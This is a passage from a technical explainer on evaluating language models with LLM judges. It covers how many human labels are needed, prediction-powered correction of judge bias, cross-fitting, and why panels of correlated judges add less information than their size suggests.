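These are 95% intervals. For a model with a true score of 0.60, people would have to label about 230 random answers to find 138 correct ones, and about 810 to find 323 incorrect ones. For a model with a true score of 0.90, finding 323 incorrect answers would take about 3,200 labels, so specificity is hardest to measure on the strongest models.

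An evaluator can correct a score without knowing the judge's accuracy this precisely. In the running example, 200 random labels measure specificity to within about 10 points and J to within 11. With PPI++ and unlimited judged answers, the same labels estimate the benchmark score to within 5.3 points.

Checking whether a change has improved the judge takes more labels than many developers collect. If a new prompt corrects the judge's verdict on 9% of answers and makes a correct verdict wrong on 4%, the judge's agreement with the labels rises by 5 percentage points. An evaluator who runs both prompts on the same answers needs about 400 labelled answers for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With 100, the new prompt would quite often look no better than the old one.

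#### Choosing which answers to label

Carefully selecting which answers to label can reduce the number of labels needed to measure a judge. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) derives a bound on how many labels it takes to estimate a judge's intraclass correlation with people. It also proposes seven ways to select answers for labelling, which improved the precision of the estimate by up to 41% compared with random selection.

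A later method, from *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), uses other language models' scores to choose which answers people label. Several models score every answer, and the researchers calculate how strongly the judge's scores correlate with theirs. They then draw 20 random subsets of the answers, and people label the subset whose correlation is closest to that of the full set. A subset that is typical of the judge's correlation with other models may also be typical of its correlation with people.

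This reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5% across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement. The two figures are consistent, because error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. In a medical example with expensive experts, the method saved up to $1,042. It was less effective for deciding whether a judge exceeded a required level of reliability, where it beat random selection in 65% of comparisons.

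This approach accepts some bias in exchange for a smaller total error. The chosen subset is also not a simple random sample, so the standard PPI++ interval doesn't strictly apply. An evaluator who mainly wants a corrected benchmark score should label a random or stratified sample instead.

### When is it worth spending labels on a better judge?

Suppose that an evaluator has m labels and spends s of them on improving the judge. The remaining m − s labels correct the score. With unlimited judged answers, the variance changes from θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/m to the same expression with the new ρ² and m − s labels. The variance falls only if

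new ρ² > old ρ² + (s/m)(1 − old ρ²).

Using a quarter of the labels to improve the judge makes the benchmark score more precise only if the share of the variation that the judge can't predict falls by more than a quarter. In the running example, that share is 0.615. Using 50 of the 200 labels this way therefore helps only if the share falls below 0.461, which means raising ρ² from 0.385 to at least 0.54. If the judge's sensitivity stayed the same, its specificity would have to rise from 0.70 to about 0.83.

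The table shows the ρ² that a judge must exceed after training:

| Share of labels spent on training | Starting ρ² of 0.20 | Starting ρ² of 0.385 | Starting ρ² of 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) derives a similar rule for when a trained judge gives a more precise score than the human labels alone. The judge's ρ² only has to exceed the share of labels spent on training, which is 0.25 in the example. This matches the formula above with a starting ρ² of zero. An evaluator who already has a useful judge should apply the stricter test, which uses that judge's ρ² as the starting value. Raising ρ² from 0.385 to 0.50 would easily satisfy the paper's rule, but the score would be less precise than if all 200 labels had gone into correcting the original judge.

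The relevance-grading results give a rough idea of when it is worth using labels to train a judge. If α is treated as a correlation and squared, training on 16 labels per query reduced the unpredictable share of the variance by about 24% to 31% for the written programs. That would be worthwhile if the evaluator had more than about 50 to 70 labels per query in total. For Sonnet on the short passages, the reduction was only 5% to 18%, so the evaluator would need about 90 to 330 labels per query.

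Using labels to improve the judge is much easier to justify when many models share it. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 labels split evenly across ten models and uses 50 of them to improve the judge. Each model still has 195 labels instead of 200, so ρ² only has to rise from 0.385 to 0.40 to offset the loss. This assumes the judge improves equally on all ten models.

#### How to divide the labels

Ye and colleagues also work out the best division when the improvement follows a *power law*, in which each additional label helps less than the one before. They tested this by predicting critics' ratings of wines from the text of their reviews. These are not judged answers, but the statistical problem is the same. After training on s reviews, the variance of the prediction error was close to

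11.06 × s^(−0.318) + 2.17.

The second term is the error that would remain with this method however much training data is used. The variance is about 4.7 after training on 100 reviews, about 3.4 after 1,000, and about 2.9 after 5,000.

With 10,000 labels, the formula gives 10.3% as the best share to use for training. In the experiment, a 10% share gave the narrowest intervals, and anything from 5% to 20% was nearly as good. With 1,000 labels, the same curve implies a share of about 14%. The share can never exceed 0.318/1.318, or 24%, so most of the labels should always go to the correction. Overall, the method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than averaging human ratings alone. When labels were very scarce, prompting a model and correcting its output worked better than training one.

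Squared error, the usual training objective, penalises a constant bias that the correction would remove anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore train the model to make its errors consistent rather than small. This reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42% compared with training on squared error.

### Can the same labels do both jobs?

Using all the labels both to train the judge and to correct the score would avoid dividing them, but the correction would fail. If the judge in the running example memorised all 200 labels but learned nothing general, its measured error on those answers would be zero and PPI would subtract nothing. It would make the same mistakes as before on all the other answers, so the score would still be about 6 points too high. The interval would also be far too narrow, because the judge would appear to predict the labels perfectly.

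Real judges rarely memorise everything, but choosing a prompt by its results can cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 labelled answers, and each prompt's true agreement rate is 82%. If the prompts' mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will typically agree with about 89% of the labels. Prompts for the same model tend to share mistakes, which makes the overestimate smaller.

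*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) appears to have overfitted a judge prompt to its labelled data. The paper labelled 540 model outputs for faithfulness to their input data, then repeatedly revised the prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro matched those labels more closely. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.555 on the 540 outputs but only 0.350 on 108 outputs not used for tuning. With so few held-out labels, some of the drop could be chance. But Kimi, whose results were not used to revise the prompt, scored 0.712 on the 540 outputs and 0.711 on the 108 with the same prompt, so the 108 were probably not just harder to judge. The paper used Kimi as its main judge.

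#### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting, the technique for setting the PPI++ weight without reusing labels, also works for training a judge. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this version. With 200 labels and five parts, the steps are:

1. Divide the labelled answers at random into five groups of 40.
2. Train five judges, each on the 160 labels outside one group.
3. Have each judge grade the 40 answers it did not train on, and compare its verdicts with the human labels.
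4. Have all five judges grade the unlabelled answers, and average their verdicts.
5. Apply the correction, using the errors from all 200 labelled answers.

Each label is used to train four of the five judges and correct the fifth, so no judge grades an answer it was trained on. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the PPI++ variance formula still holds in large samples if the original ρ² is replaced with the ρ² of the five judges' average verdict. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* reaches a similar conclusion and finds that training adds no error in large samples, even if the judge never learns the correct relationship.

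Cross-fitting makes small improvements worthwhile. Suppose training raises ρ² in the running example from 0.385 to 0.45. If the evaluator sets aside 50 of the 200 labels for training, the standard error rises from 2.7 to 3.0 points. With cross-fitting, it falls from 2.7 to 2.6 points.

Cross-fitting requires the evaluator to train five judges and pay for five sets of verdicts. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) allows a cheaper version, in which one judge trained on all the labels grades the unlabelled answers. The theory also assumes that the five judges become nearly identical as the number of labels grows. With few labels, they may differ a lot, and the large-sample formula could then be too optimistic. Related answers must also stay in the same group. Hashemi and colleagues, for example, had about three ratings of each conversation and kept them together when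 they tested their network on held-out data.

The method works only for training that an evaluator can repeat from scratch. A person who improves a prompt by reading the judge's mistakes can't forget the first 160 labels before starting on the next 160. Checking a hand-written prompt therefore still requires a separate set of labels that nobody looks at until the prompt is final.

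## Does combining several judges help?

An evaluator can have several judges grade each answer and combine their verdicts, usually by majority vote. This helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Language models often make the same mistakes, so nine judges can provide little more information than two independent ones.

### If the judges erred independently

Suppose that three judges are each right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

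0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

With five such judges, the majority is right 94% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, under two assumptions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls competence and independence. Competence means that each voter is right more than half the time. If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

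A more accurate vote can still give a more biased score. This table shows panels of independent judges that each have the running example's error rates, with a true score of 0.60:

| Judges | Agreement rate | Judge bias | ρ² | Label multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | +6.0 points | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 90% | +7.0 points | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 93% | +6.0 points | 0.73 | 3.8 |

Voting among three judges cuts wrongful rejections from 10% to 3% of correct answers, but wrongful acceptances only from 30% to 22% of incorrect answers. The bias grows because fewer wrongful rejections remain to cancel the wrongful acceptances. The panel helps only after a correction with human labels, because its ρ² is higher than a single judge's.

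### When judges make the same mistakes

Count each judge's error on an answer as 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of this number and r the correlation between two judges' errors. The average error of k judges then has variance

[kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Independent judges would have a variance of v divided by their number. The panel is therefore equivalent to this many independent judges:

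effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

However many judges the evaluator adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/r. With r = 0.4, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, nine to 2.1 and an unlimited number to 2.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

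A similar formula gives the precision of a corrected benchmark score, but it uses the correlation c between the judges' verdicts instead of their errors. Averaging equally good judges leaves the covariance with the human labels unchanged and reduces the variance of the verdicts, so

panel ρ² = kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)c).

If the running example's judge were combined with similar judges at c = 0.6, a panel of three would have a ρ² of 0.53 and a panel of five would have 0.57. Adding more judges could not raise ρ² above 0.385/0.6 = 0.64, which gives a label multiplier of 2.8. Correlations of this size are realistic. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that the correlation between the scores of 13 judges averaged 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. The gains from adding judges flattened at about three.

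Each extra judge also adds to the cost of judging every answer. Suppose a human label costs $1 and a verdict costs 1 cent. With the best mix of labels and verdicts, one judge cuts the variance by 28% compared with spending the whole budget on labels. Three judges with c = 0.6 cut it by 34%, and five by 32%.

### How independent are real judges?

Querying one judge several times gives the least independent panel, and it can remove only the judge's own inconsistency. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar. Panels of one, three and five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B had accuracies of 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482. Going from one verdict to five therefore corrected a net total of about eight of the 419 pairs. Because this judge is right less than half the time, a panel of five verdicts with independent errors would have been less accurate than a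 single verdict, at 0.43.

The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries drawn from a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for those drawn from a single MiniMax model. Yang, Hou and Yang used these correlations to predict each jury's accuracy, assuming that each answer has its own chance of being judged correctly. When the correlation is high, most of these chances are close to 0 or 1, so more verdicts rarely change the outcome. On LLMBar, their predictions were typically off by 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independent errors. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

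Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a more varied panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. It was between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other tests:

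| Test | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

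Part of the correlation comes from ambiguous items. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, and several judges may choose the same defensible minority answer. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The comparison with the best judge is also somewhat unfair to panels, because finding the best judge takes human labels. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels for online shopping, the panel beat every individual judge, even though its 21 judge configurations had an effective number of only about 2.6.

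Newer models do not seem to be more independent. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave Kohli's three language tasks to 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The effective number of independent judges was between 1.97 and 2.23, which implies an average error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49. They also compared how the panel and 100 people split their votes among the possible answers. The panel matched the human split about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would.

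#### Choosing and weighting the judges

Using models from different developers helps, but the benefit varies. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

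An evaluator who has labels can look for judges that make different errors. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. On each of the four datasets they tested, at least one replacement made the panel 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and 25% to 56% more diverse on their measure. The judges they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

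Weighting the votes helps less. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight, and separately tried estimating each judge's error rates from the judges' disagreements. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges.

Another way to combine judges is a *cascade*, in which a cheap judge grades everything and passes its least confident verdicts to a more expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested cascades on nine sets of human-graded answers. The cheap judge was Jev, a decision model like those in the Kev family, and the others were language models that reason before answering. Despite this difference in design, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on rating scales, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

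The best cascade that started with Jev was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold tuned on the test answers. But on seven of the nine sets, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much. Taking the median verdict of several judges never gave a statistically significant improvement over the most accurate judge.

### Rotating judges across answers

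Having every judge grade every answer multiplies the cost. Zhu and colleagues propose *CyclicJudge*, in which the judges take turns instead. With five judges and 80 questions, each judge grades the answers to 16 questions, so the evaluator pays for 80 verdicts, as with one judge.

The method rests on splitting each score into the model's ability plus four other parts:

- the *scenario*, or how hard the question is for this model;
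- the *generation*, or how good this particular answer is compared with the model's usual answer to the question;
- the *judge*, or how lenient this judge is compared with the panel's average;
- the *residual*, which covers the judge's inconsistency and any interactions, such as a judge being strict only on maths.

Zhu and colleagues measured the variance of each part on MT-Bench, where judges give scores from 1 to 10. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the variances were 1.530 for scenario, 0.266 for generation, 0.947 for judge and 1.486 for residual. The typical error of its average score over 80 questions, measured against the five judges' long-run average, follows from these figures:

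| Who grades | Answers per question | Verdicts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen judge grades everything | 1 | 80 | 0.99 |
| A random judge for each answer | 1 | 80 | 0.23 |
| Five judges in rotation | 1 | 80 | 0.20 |
| All five judges grade every answer | 1 | 400 | 0.16 |
| Five judges in rotation | 5 | 400 | 0.15 |

Rotating the judges gives each one an equal share of the answers, so their differences in leniency cancel exactly. Choosing a judge at random for each answer works nearly as well, so most of the improvement comes from using several judges rather than from rotating them.

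Zhu and colleagues report that rotation has 30% to 35% less variance than random choice when each question gets five verdicts. That comparison leaves out the variance from the choice of questions. When that variance is included, the reduction for Qwen 2.5 7B is about 9%.

Rotation can also prevent ranking errors. One judge's leniency varied by up to 1.7 points between models, partly because of self-preference. The Qwen judge ranked its own model first of three, while the Llama and GPT judges ranked it last.

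#### The error all judges share

Rotation can't remove an error that all the judges share. CyclicJudge defines the judges' biases to add up to zero, so a model's "true ability" is the score the panel would give on average. If all five judges rate answers half a point higher than people would, the rotated score will average half a point too high, and adding judges with the same tendency won't change that.

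Shared errors of this kind are common. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with people on seven sets of answers rated on a scale. On six of them, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did on average. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of an answer's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Averaging such judges measures length more consistently but doesn't bring the ratings closer to those people give.

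An evaluator with human labels can correct an error that the judges share by applying PPI++, the same method that corrects a single judge's bias, to the panel's average verdict.

### How many labels does a panel need?

Evaluators can also use labels to set each judge's weight. Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that evaluators who have labels should keep weak judges. Li gives a judge with accuracy a on the labelled comparisons a weight of log(a/(1 − a)). A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its negative weight reverses its verdicts. A calibration curve then adjusts the combined probability to match the labels.

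Li compared full panels with the few most accurate judges on four benchmarks, using *log-loss*, which is low when the method gives a high probability to the correct answer. On RewardBench, the full panel of 104 judges, most of them specialised scoring models, reached a log-loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the best five judges needed more than 300. Without the calibration curve, the best five were more accurate, at 95.9% against 93.6% for the full panel.

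But the calibrated results look too good. Each wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the total log-loss, so the full panel's average of 0.016 on JudgeBench means that at most 2.3% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 26% before calibration. A calibration curve normally changes the probabilities without changing their order, so it shouldn't be able to fix nearly all of these mistakes. The data may have listed the correct answer in the same position almost every time, which would let the curve predict it without the judges. The figures of 75 and 300 labels are therefore weak evidence about how many labels a panel needs.

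Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, stress that each added judge also uses up labels. An evaluator needs some labels to choose the judges, some to fit the method that combines them, and some to check which combination works best. They suggest a default split of 1:2:1 among these tasks.

The number of labels needed to fit a combination of judges depends on the method. A weighted vote has roughly one weight per judge. A full table estimates the chance that an answer is correct for every possible pattern of verdicts. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and each further judge doubles that number, so many patterns will have few labels or none.

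With seven judges and four benchmarks, simple methods such as weighted votes had a lower squared error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of those. The table had the lower error when Zhu, Xie and Rao simulated labels that depended on the combination of six verdicts, so that no single verdict was informative. As the number of labels used for fitting rose from 16 to 1,024, the table's squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061, and the share of new answers with a pattern of verdicts not seen in fitting fell from 77% to zero.

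The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Li's method is a weighted vote with a few extra parameters, the kind of simple method that usually performed best in the other paper. Both papers also find that a judge's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it is worth adding. But Li would start with every judge and remove one only for a specific reason, such as unreadable verdicts, while Zhu, Xie and Rao would start with one strong judge or a simple average and make the panel more complex only if separate labels show an improvement.

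Both papers are about predicting the right verdict for each comparison, but their results are also relevant to the precision of a benchmark score. If the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, their squared error equals the variance in the human labels that the panel can't predict. On Chatbot Arena votes, the simple methods had a squared error of 0.232 when fitted on 400 labels. If the votes are evenly split, their variance is 0.25, and the label multiplier is 0.25/0.232 ≈ 1.08. Six of those seven judges had only 7 to 12 billion parameters. Gemma 4 31B alone had an implied multiplier of 1.10, based on its accuracy on a different sample of Arena votes.
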